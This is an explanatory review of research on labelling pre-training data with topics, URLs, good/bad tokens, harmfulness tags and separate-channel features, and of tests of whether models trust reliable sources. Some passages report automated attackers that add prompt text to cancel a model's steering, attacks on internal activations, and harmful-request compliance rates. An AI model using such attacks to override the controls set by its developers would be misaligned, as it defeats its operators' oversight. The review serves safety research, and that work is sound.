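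A model trained with topic and format labels learned what they meant. Its average benchmark score rose from 46.7% to 47.5% when Fan and colleagues added a suitable topic and format to each benchmark's prompts, such as literature and creative writing for a test on passages from stories. The average for the model trained with quality scores rose from 46.6% to 47.0% when they gave every prompt the top score, and the average for the model trained with URLs rose from 47.8% to 48.3% when they added suitable addresses.

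Some of this gain only made up for losses. Without a label, the models trained with coarse topics and quality scores had done worse on CommonsenseQA than the unlabelled model. Adding the label raised both scores by more than three points, which accounts for nearly half of the topic model's total gain and almost all of the quality model's. Fan and colleagues do not report testing the unlabelled model with the same labels on these benchmarks, so part of the effect may come from the ordinary meaning of the words in the labels.

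A topic label may help control what a model writes even if it doesn't help the model learn much. The label has much more influence at the start of a text and adds little once the opening lines have made the topic clear. After "Paris is known for", the next words could be about food, finance, crime or music, and a topic label settles the choice. Once the model has written a sentence about music, its own words keep it on the subject.

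The model also sees many examples of each coarse label. With 576 combinations, 100 billion training tokens provide over 170 million per combination on average, while most websites contribute only a handful of documents. A person can also ask for a "personal blog" about entertainment without thinking of a website that publishes one. In Fan and colleagues' examples, changing the topic had an obvious effect, and changing the format had a subtler one. A news article about music in Paris named a composer and gave his dates, while a personal blog on the same subject was chattier.

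If this explanation is right, topic labels should lose most of their influence when the prompt is long and clearly about something else. Fan and colleagues didn't test this because they used only short prompts.

### Good and bad tokens

A text's topic or website doesn't show whether the text is acceptable. A developer who wants to avoid a certain kind of output can instead label the training text by whether it is acceptable. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), two years before MeCo, with models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

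They divided each document into sentences, or into lines for program code, and scored every segment automatically. A segment with a score above a threshold got a "good" token in front of it, and any other segment got a "bad" token. If xᵢ is a segment and cᵢ its token, the loss for a document is

−log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …).

The model therefore trains on both good and bad text and learns to tell them apart. To use the model, Korbak and colleagues start the text with the good token. Unlike in MeCo, the loss includes the tokens, so the model also learns to predict when bad text is coming and could insert a bad token itself. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the researchers set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation for toxicity and personal information.

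The experiment covered three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. The average toxicity score of the model's writing fell almost 13-fold, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with the tokens, and was still falling at the end of training. Training with the tokens gave slightly better results than ordinary training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but worse results on writing working code.

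Gao and colleagues copied their toxicity test from this paper, including the number of samples and the classifier, Detoxify. But the two results mean different things, because Korbak and colleagues also used Detoxify to label their training text. Their model could therefore have learned the classifier's quirks, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues' model wasn't trained on Detoxify scores, so this can't explain why it produced fewer toxic texts.

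Korbak and colleagues also tested removing the bad text. They dropped documents with a low average score and trained for longer on the rest, so that the total amount of training stayed the same. For code style, the filtered model broke the rules less often than the one trained with tokens, and in the other two tasks filtering ranked first or second among the methods. But for personal information and code, the filtered models' general predictions moved furthest from those of a much larger model, GPT-3 or its coding version, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. The case for tokens over filtering is that the model can still learn grammar and facts from a rude page, and that a token can mark one bad sentence without marking the whole document as bad.

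The tokens worked better when the researchers used them from the start of training. The personal-information score then ended at 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the tokens were introduced only for the second half. The models trained with tokens throughout were also harder to provoke into bad output with hostile prompts. After ten rounds of such prompts, their scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they were still rising and had not begun to level off.

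### Harmfulness tags

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) applied the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and to more serious harms, such as fraud, malware and violence. Classifiers scored each piece of web text for risk from 0 to 5. The researchers then inserted a special tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model could learn to associate it with unsafe text.

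One method uses the model's own prediction of the tag as a warning, instead of putting a label in the prompt. The model generates several possible continuations and calculates the probability that the tag would follow each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and chooses among the rest by how likely they are as text. Unlike a web address in a prompt, the tag is predicted from the text, and that prediction then determines which continuations are kept.

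The main measure was the share of harmful requests a model complied with. Before this test, the models had received ordinary safety training and then brief training on mathematics problems, which can weaken the effects of safety training even though the problems are harmless. The changes in the table are to the pre-training data.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
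| Only text with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding risky text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Adding dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Adding educational text about the harms | 20.0% |
| Adding harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Removing all the risky text made the model slightly more compliant. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the safest text is also a smaller and narrower collection, and a five-point rise is modest when each model was trained only once.

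The result is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' finding that models trained on filtered data were less toxic than the ordinary model. They mostly measured what a model writes unprompted, and a model trained on fewer insults produces fewer of them. Maini and colleagues measured how a model answers a harmful request, which it has to recognise as harmful before it can refuse.

The tags gave the largest single drop after the other changes, from 20% to about 8%. They also did better than tags introduced only after pre-training, with which the model complied with about 30% of requests. But this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model with late tags had ordinary pre-training, while the researchers tested tags in pre-training together with the rewritten text, refusals and educational material. The researchers also don't make clear whether the 8% depends on the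 tag-avoiding search. No experiment compares tags alone with removal alone, so the table shows that removal was a poor strategy here and that tags helped when combined with the other changes, but not how much tags would help by themselves.

### When someone else writes the prompt

A web address or a good token is part of the model's input, and other people usually write some of that input. Castillo and colleagues point out that those people's wording can change which source the model infers, even without a label.

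Placing a label first only partly solves the problem. In principle, the model then doesn't need to infer the source from the wording. But in training the label always matched the text, so the model never saw a prompt that begins with Wikipedia's address and continues like a forum, and its training doesn't determine whether it should follow the label or the wording. The same conflict can arise without hostile intent when a user pastes in a long web page for the model to summarise.

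Castillo and colleagues address this by keeping the label out of the text. Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and consists of an encoder and a decoder of equal depth and width. The encoder processes the labels, and the decoder processes the text and predicts the next token. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every layer, but no information flows back, so nothing in a prompt can alter how the encoder represents the labels.

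To make the labels, the researchers split the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu into segments of roughly 256 tokens. They ran each segment through Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which of 65,536 features were active. After discarding unclear features and merging similar ones, they had 844, each with a short description. For every segment, the encoder receives the features most strongly active in the upcoming text, and usually some that are absent, in randomly varying numbers. This gives developers far more choice than good and bad tokens do, and they don't have to decide before training which behaviours will matter.

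A model could still ignore the labels if the earlier text predicted the next segment well enough. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces at random, so a page on volcanoes might continue with half a recipe. At these joins the preceding text is misleading, and only the labels help predict what comes next. The splicing thus increases the conditional mutual information between the label and the next segment, given the preceding text.

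A user steers the model by describing a concept in one sentence, which a small additional network translates into a setting for the 844 features. A user can also derive the setting from example texts, which works slightly better.

### How well the separate channel steers

The evaluation used 100 concepts, with ten ordinary instructions for each. One concept was vocabulary about connections in electrical circuits and networks. A good reply had to include the concept and still answer the instruction. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded replies from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept was present, and also graded their fluency and their relevance to the instruction.

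The comparison models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which were only given the concept in their prompt, and two versions of Pythia-2.8B. Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned both Pythia versions on the same steered conversations as their own model, with the concept written in the prompt either as an instruction or as a list of features. The last column, which covers the first 50 concepts, shows how much of the concept score remained when an automated attacker added text to the prompt to cancel the steering.

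| Model and method | Concept score, no attack | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel set from examples | 1.31 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | 1.19 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow an instruction | 1.61 | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a feature list | 1.13 | 73% |

Without an attack, the separate channel has no clear advantage. It scored higher than prompting the two stronger models, but the difference could be due to chance, and its replies were less fluent and less relevant than those models' replies. The trained Pythia model given the concept in plain text scored highest. Castillo and colleagues note that this comparison favours Pythia because it saw concepts in the same form in training and testing.

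The separate channel's advantage appears when someone tries to counteract the steering. Against the first attacker, plain prompting lost most of its effect, while the separate channel lost very little. Training on the steered conversations protected the text-based methods surprisingly well against this attacker, but less well against stronger ones. A second attacker defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts in the Pythia model trained on instructions, and for 2 of 37 in Mancelle-3B. When an attacker could also see the model's parameters, the two Pythia models kept 33% to 42% of their concept scores, and Mancelle-3B kept 81%.

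These models differ in much more than the channel. Mancelle-3B trained on about 500 billion tokens, with 54 billion tokens repeated many times, while Pythia trained on 300 billion and the other two on more than 10 trillion. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a smaller Mancelle with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million, using the same source documents and number of steps. The smaller Mancelle steered more strongly or more fluently than the methods applied to the ordinary model. After the attacks on the prompt, its concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model's best method reached at most 0.83. The two runs still differed in how they packed documents and in one setting that limits the size of parameters, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap this large.

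The comparison can't distinguish the effect of pre-training with labels from the effect of putting them in a separate channel, because the ordinary model had neither. Pre-training a third model with the same features written into the text, as MeCo does with web domains, would show how much the separate channel adds. If that model also resisted attacks well, early training with labels would be the main cause.

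### Limits of the separate channel

Mancelle-3B scored slightly below the ordinary fine-tuned Pythia model on several benchmarks, such as MMLU's exam questions (35.0% against 38.6%). Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the data almost ten times, which they did because labelling takes a lot of computing. Labelling took 5% to 10% of their computing budget, and they estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the pre-training itself.

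The grades are also approximate. Three people rated 150 of the replies, and their grades matched the language model's 60% of the time for the concept and 42% of the time for fluency. The people agreed with one another on the concept 54% of the time, so the mismatch is partly because such replies are hard to grade.

The separation blocks only one route of attack. Attacks that write directly into the model's internal activations weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods, though ordinary users don't have the access these attacks require. The decoder also still reads the prompt, so the prompt continues to influence every word of the output.

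A less obvious weakness is that when nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt influences them. Steering only blends the chosen setting with these predictions. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone could word a prompt to make the model predict the wrong features, though they expect this would require access to the model's parameters.

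## Whether models learn which sources to believe

A model can imitate a source without giving its claims any extra weight, so testing whether it believes the source requires conflicting claims in the training text and a question that names no source. In 2023, two groups ran such tests by fine-tuning pre-trained models, which means training them further. Their models gave more weight to the source that agreed with the rest of the training text. Other researchers have tested how models treat sources named in a prompt, and the results were much less encouraging.

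### How prediction can reward reliability

Suppose one website dates a bridge to 1890, another dates it to 1920, and the two claims are equally common in the corpus. If the wording of an unattributed sentence fits both sites equally well, and nothing else in the corpus bears on the date, the mixture formula gives each date a probability of one half, whichever site is right.

Other documents, such as local histories and quiz pages, can change this if they usually agree with the first site on the subjects they share. A model that learns this pattern can predict new documents better by relying on the first site's claims, even about a bridge that only the two sites mention.

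Reliability here means agreement with other training text. This standard will often favour accurate sources, but conspiracy sites that copy one another could look just as reliable.

### Two news sources with different records

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 imaginary chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, each matching one of the two publications. The researchers defined a publication's reliability as the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched it.

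They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. It had read only conflicting descriptions of these, so any preference had to come from the publications' names or their records on other chatbots. The results are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which publication to follow, but the scores don't measure how strongly it favoured TechNews. If TechNews is right 75% of the time, an ideal predictor gives TechNews's description a probability of 0.75. A model that always outputs its most probable answer would match TechNews every time, even if TechNews were right only 55% of the time.

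TechNews was also the more reliable publication in every uneven condition. Its name may have contributed to the results, since a technology publication sounds like a better authority on chatbots. The 60% result in the even condition is consistent with a small effect of this kind, but not one large enough to explain the other rows.

In the test, the model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried to find out whether a model would act on the more reliable description, for instance by answering in German if that was the chatbot's task. Their early results were inconclusive.

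### Random tags that mark definitions

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used random strings as source tags to remove the influence of meaningful names. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they gave random aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training examples contained questions about the aliases and their answers. For example, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "Queen".

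In the first stage, one tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that contradicted them. A contradictory definition might link the alias abc to Socrates, for example, while the answers about abc placed that person in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. These definitions were all true, whichever tag they had. The researchers then tested the model on questions about the new aliases.

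They divided the people into eight groups, four of which were controls:

| Stage | What the model read about the group | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions, and true definitions with the reliable tag | 25% |
| 1 | Questions, and false definitions with the unreliable tag | 25% |
| 1 (control) | Questions with aliases, no definitions | 10% |
| 1 (control) | Questions with real names | 10% |
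| 2 | True definitions with the reliable tag | 8% |
| 2 | True definitions with the unreliable tag | 8% |
| 2 (control) | True definitions with a tag the model had never seen | 8% |
| Neither (control) | Nothing | 6% |

The controls show how much the definitions add. A model can answer some questions about an unknown alias by guessing, since questions about gender or occupation have few likely answers. It can also infer a person's identity from the answers to other questions. After the first stage, the model did better on aliases with true definitions than on aliases with none. It did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on those with none, so it had absorbed some of the false definitions too.

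After the second stage, the model answered questions more accurately about aliases defined with the reliable tag than about aliases defined with the unreliable tag. Both kinds of definition were equally true, and the model's training loss on them was almost the same, so the difference must come from what the first stage had taught the model about the tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They describe the effect as small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

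In one control, however, definitions with the new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag on the direct question about names. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. But when the researchers merged the two stages, the reliable tag did better than the new one, and they have no explanation for the difference.

They also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When the tags were right half the time, the model treated them the same. When the reliable tag marked true definitions 95% of the time and the unreliable tag marked false ones 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. The training questions about those aliases contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones, so a source's good record can outweigh direct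 evidence that a claim is wrong.

The model may have learned to treat the tags more like grammar than like sources. If everything after a tag is false, the model can learn that the tag means "is not", and a statement with that tag then gives it no reason to link the alias to the name. The researchers consider this reading insightful but say that it wouldn't have predicted their results, because no training question in the second stage rewarded the model for applying such a meaning. Real unreliable sources are also right much of the time, which is closer to the 75% condition in Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

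### An explanation based on gradients

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main hypothesis concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that loss fastest, and a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small plain gradient step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

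−η × (g_d · g_q).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering the question.

The hypothesis is that the first stage moves the parameters to a region where the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag are better aligned with the gradients for the matching questions. This alignment helps the model answer training questions, while the same alignment for the unreliable tag would make its answers worse. In the second stage, a gradient step on a new definition with the reliable tag would then improve answers to the matching questions more than a step on one with the unreliable tag.

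To test this, the researchers measured gradients during the first stage for definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more aligned for the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts. But this measurement nearly restates the result, since a small training step on a definition can improve an answer only if their gradients are aligned. It doesn't explain why training produces the alignment.

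One possible cause of the tags' effect is the noise in ordinary training, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Earlier theoretical work suggests that this noise favours parameters for which different batches have similar gradients, and that larger batches weaken this tendency. The tags' effect shrank as the batches grew and essentially vanished when each step used the whole dataset. However, the model also got worse at every other part of the task, so the cause remains uncertain.

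Alternatively, the model might store definitions from both sources and retrieve mainly the reliable ones when it answers. The researchers tested this with a linear probe on the model's activations during test questions. With the standard word order, the probe could not identify which tag had marked an alias's definition. The source had apparently affected what the model learned, but information about the source was no longer available when the model answered. A model like this could favour reliable sources but be unable to report where it had learned a fact.

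### From fine-tuning to pre-training

Both experiments began with models pre-trained on text that included facts about Cleopatra and much about reliable and unreliable publications. To test whether that background is necessary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a very small network from scratch on an artificial task. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The tags again had an effect, which was weak but highly statistically significant. The researchers also found this effect in an image-recognition network trained on handwritten digits.

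This shows that networks can learn to weight sources without prior knowledge of language, but a list of numbers is very different from a web corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left it to future work to test this on the kind of data used to train real language models. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token worked when models were trained from scratch on sentences, but it marked facts that recurred often rather than facts that other documents confirmed.

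*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reinterprets both 2023 experiments as inference to an explanation. The source's reliability is the hypothesis that explains why other training text agrees or disagrees with its claims. This describes what the models achieve, but not how gradient training produces it.

Some findings suggest that the effect could be stronger in larger models. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers had expected this, because their test relies on facts about famous people that small models may not know. They also found the effect in GPT-Neo, Llama-2-7B and T5-3B, which differ from Pythia in design or training data.

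Other findings suggest that this effect could be weak on ordinary text. The tags affected answers to the direct question about names only when the alias came before the name in the definition, but web pages state facts in varying orders. Web pages also rarely carry a consistent mark of their source, and most sites have too few documents in a corpus for a model to learn how reliable they are. A model could more easily learn that encyclopedia-like prose tends to agree with other text than learn the same about one small site.

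### Conflicting sources in a prompt

There is much more evidence about models that read documents at the time of use, such as when they search the web. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested models for what they call media literacy, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so the models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of Encyclopedia Britannica, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan-fiction site or an unattributed conspiracy text. Each document came with a matching web address or was marked as unknown.

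The test has three tasks, and each prompt includes an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one task, the model gets a factual question and a single unreliable document containing an answer, and should reply that it doesn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers, and the model should give the reliable document's answer. In the third, the model writes a summary from both kinds of document and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. The table shows error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source and Britannica as the reliable source in the tasks that have one.

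| Model | Answered from 4chan alone | Failed to give Britannica's answer | Used 4chan's claim in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When two sources disagreed, all five models had error rates far below the 50% expected from choosing at random. But when 4chan's claim was the only answer available, four of them repeated it more than 90% of the time. Choosing the better of two sources is evidently easier for these models than rejecting a bad one when there is no alternative.

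Reddit misled models more than 4chan did. When Reddit contradicted Britannica, Llama made errors 40.7% of the time and GPT-4o 27.7%. Models that reason at length before answering did better, with error rates of 1.5% for o3 and o4-mini. Larger models within the Llama and Gemma families had no consistent advantage over smaller ones.

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could correctly state which sources were better, but did not consistently act on this. In one summary task, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that a fan-fiction page was not a factual source, but its final summary still mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

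Some of the errors were cases where the model declined to answer. The researchers also tested 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a harmless contradiction such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini failed to give the Reuters answer 24% of the time, but it declined to answer in 22% of cases, so it rarely, if ever, gave the unreliable site's answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score better.

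*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly available models using invented sources to avoid well-known names. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring a correct judgement

A model that follows a bad source may have misjudged it, or may have judged it correctly and followed it anyway. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures with a test called Learn2Discern. The model answers a question with a number, P₁. The researchers then tell it that a named news site gave a different figure and ask again to get a second answer, P₂. The size of the update is |P₁ − P₂|.

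The site's figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 news sites vary in popularity and reliability, which the researchers took from a composite of published ratings. They paired figures with sites independently, so a model that favours reliable sites should update more on their figures, whether or not those figures are true.

Across 13 models, the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the model's update was 0.03. It was 0.032 for GPT-5, and no model exceeded 0.06. The answers range from percentages to national statistics, and these different scales could weaken the correlation. But a second measure, which compared only pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion, gave a similar result. Models made the larger update for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A site's popularity correlated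 slightly more strongly with the size of the update, at 0.07.

Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that would bring their answers closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing sources. This makes sense if a capable model compares a claim with what it has already learned and gives little weight to the claim's source.

To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate the site's reliability before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had a moderately good idea of which sites were reliable. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the published ones. The problem therefore arises partly because the models misjudge many sites and partly because they apply their own judgements inconsistently.

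The 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings influenced the answers, because finding a figure implausible might lead a model both to give the site a low rating and to ignore the figure. Asking for a rating raised the correlation with published reliability from about 0.03 to 0.089, which is still close to zero.

The test is also harder than Ahdritz and Kleiman's, because two news sites may differ only in their editorial records, whereas Britannica and 4chan differ in obvious ways. In Learn2Discern, the models also left their answers unchanged in almost half of all trials, so those trials could not show any influence from the source. When a model has high confidence in a correct answer, keeping it is reasonable even if an excellent newspaper contradicts it.

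### Advice that is declared to be wrong

Researchers can avoid having to judge the reliability of a real newspaper by stating a source's accuracy in the prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, using four-choice exam questions and two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The prompt described a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then gave the predictor's choice.

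Bayes' rule specifies the correct response. If the predictor's choice is right, the probability that it would have made that choice is r. If some other option is right, the probability is (1 − r)/3. The odds of the predicted option should therefore be multiplied by

3r / (1 − r).

At r = 25%, this equals 1, and the advice is worthless. At r = 5%, it equals 0.16, so the option's probability should fall from, say, 50% to 14%. At r = 0, the advice rules the option out.

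Both models moved towards the advice at every declared accuracy, including zero. When the prompt described the predictor as always wrong, the average probability of choosing the predicted option rose from 49% to 73% for Gemma and from 49% to 79% for Qwen. The next table gives the average change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where a positive number means a move towards the advice.

| Declared accuracy | Change required by Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
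|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

When the declared accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the correct change rises by 5.89. Gemma's rose by 0.40 and Qwen's by 1.46, so the declared accuracy influenced both models, but far less than it should have.

The models did respond to the meaning of advice in other ways. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, both models moved away from that option. A professor's positive suggestion had more influence than a dog's. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had the least, but on average it still made the models slightly more likely to choose the suggested option. The models apparently distinguish between kinds of adviser but treat almost any mention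 of an option as a reason to choose it. Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of answers per question and could not afford to test large models, which may make this mistake less often.

### Trust that depends on the kind of claim

A single reliability score is too crude for many sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a medical website may be excellent on drugs and poor on films, and they chose general news sites partly to limit this problem. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used claims about natural and spiritual causes to study how models adjust their trust according to the subject.

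Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a record of weekly river forecasts by two people in a fictional village. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each forecaster then endorsed explanations of village events that nobody could check. For example, a forecaster might attribute a recurring fever to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits of the burial ground. The models rated how likely each explanation was from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher they rated an explanation when the better forecaster endorsed it.

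| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts, and five extended it to natural causes, but it had little effect on spiritual claims. These claims started with ratings of 7 or less, which could have hidden an effect. Guan therefore repeated the test with the models answering as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap remained for four of the five models and closed for the other.

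The source's role mattered too. Guan attributed obscure, meaningless statements to a scientist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people from 24 countries had rated the scientist 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale. The models mostly favoured the scientist when the statements used the vocabulary of physics, but the spiritual leader when they used New Age language. There were only two statements of each kind, too few to show how common this reversal is.

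Models can use a source's record well in the river test, where the prompt contains every forecast and outcome. They do much worse in Learn2Discern, where they have to rely on what they learned in training about real news sites.

### Why prompts don't reveal what pre-training taught

Nearly all the models in these prompt tests had gone through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Guo and colleagues show how this obscures the effect of pre-training. They write the response of a finished model to a hint as

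A + B − C,

where A is the response of the model before post-training, B is the change that post-training makes to its answer when the hint is present, and C is the change it makes when there is no hint. An experiment on the finished model measures only the total. To find A, researchers need the earlier model, and Guo and colleagues didn't have the intermediate versions for the models they studied.

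The researchers built a small artificial example in which a network first learned that one source was informative and another carried no information. They then rewarded it equally for following either source, and it began to follow the useless one, though less than the informative one. A model could therefore learn from pre-training that a source is worthless and still follow it after post-training. The example doesn't establish that this happened to Qwen and Gemma.

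Testing a model before post-training would remove this problem, but prompting would still show how the model treats a source in its prompt, not how much it learned from that source in training. A model can describe 4chan as unreliable because many documents in its corpus do, and may still have absorbed 4chan's claims as readily as any others. Or it may have given little weight to 4chan in training, but repeat a 4chan post in its prompt because copying from the prompt is usually the best way to predict the next words. The benefit of adding a trivia site's address to a quiz question is also ambiguous, since the address may only indicate what kind of answer to write.

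Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pre-training may be part of the problem, because a model trained on unlabelled documents has to separate sources mainly by style. They propose metadata conditioning as a possible remedy but did not test it.

To test this directly, researchers would add invented facts to a pre-training corpus. Two groups of websites would make contradictory claims about these facts, equally often and in the same style. For half of the facts, other documents would confirm one group's claims. Researchers would then ask the model about the remaining facts, without naming a website and before any post-training. A second run would reverse which group the other documents support, to rule out an effect of the sites' names. In a third run, the other documents would support each group equally often, as a baseline. Repeating all three runs with and without source labels would show whether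 labels make a model more likely to believe the sources that other documents confirm.
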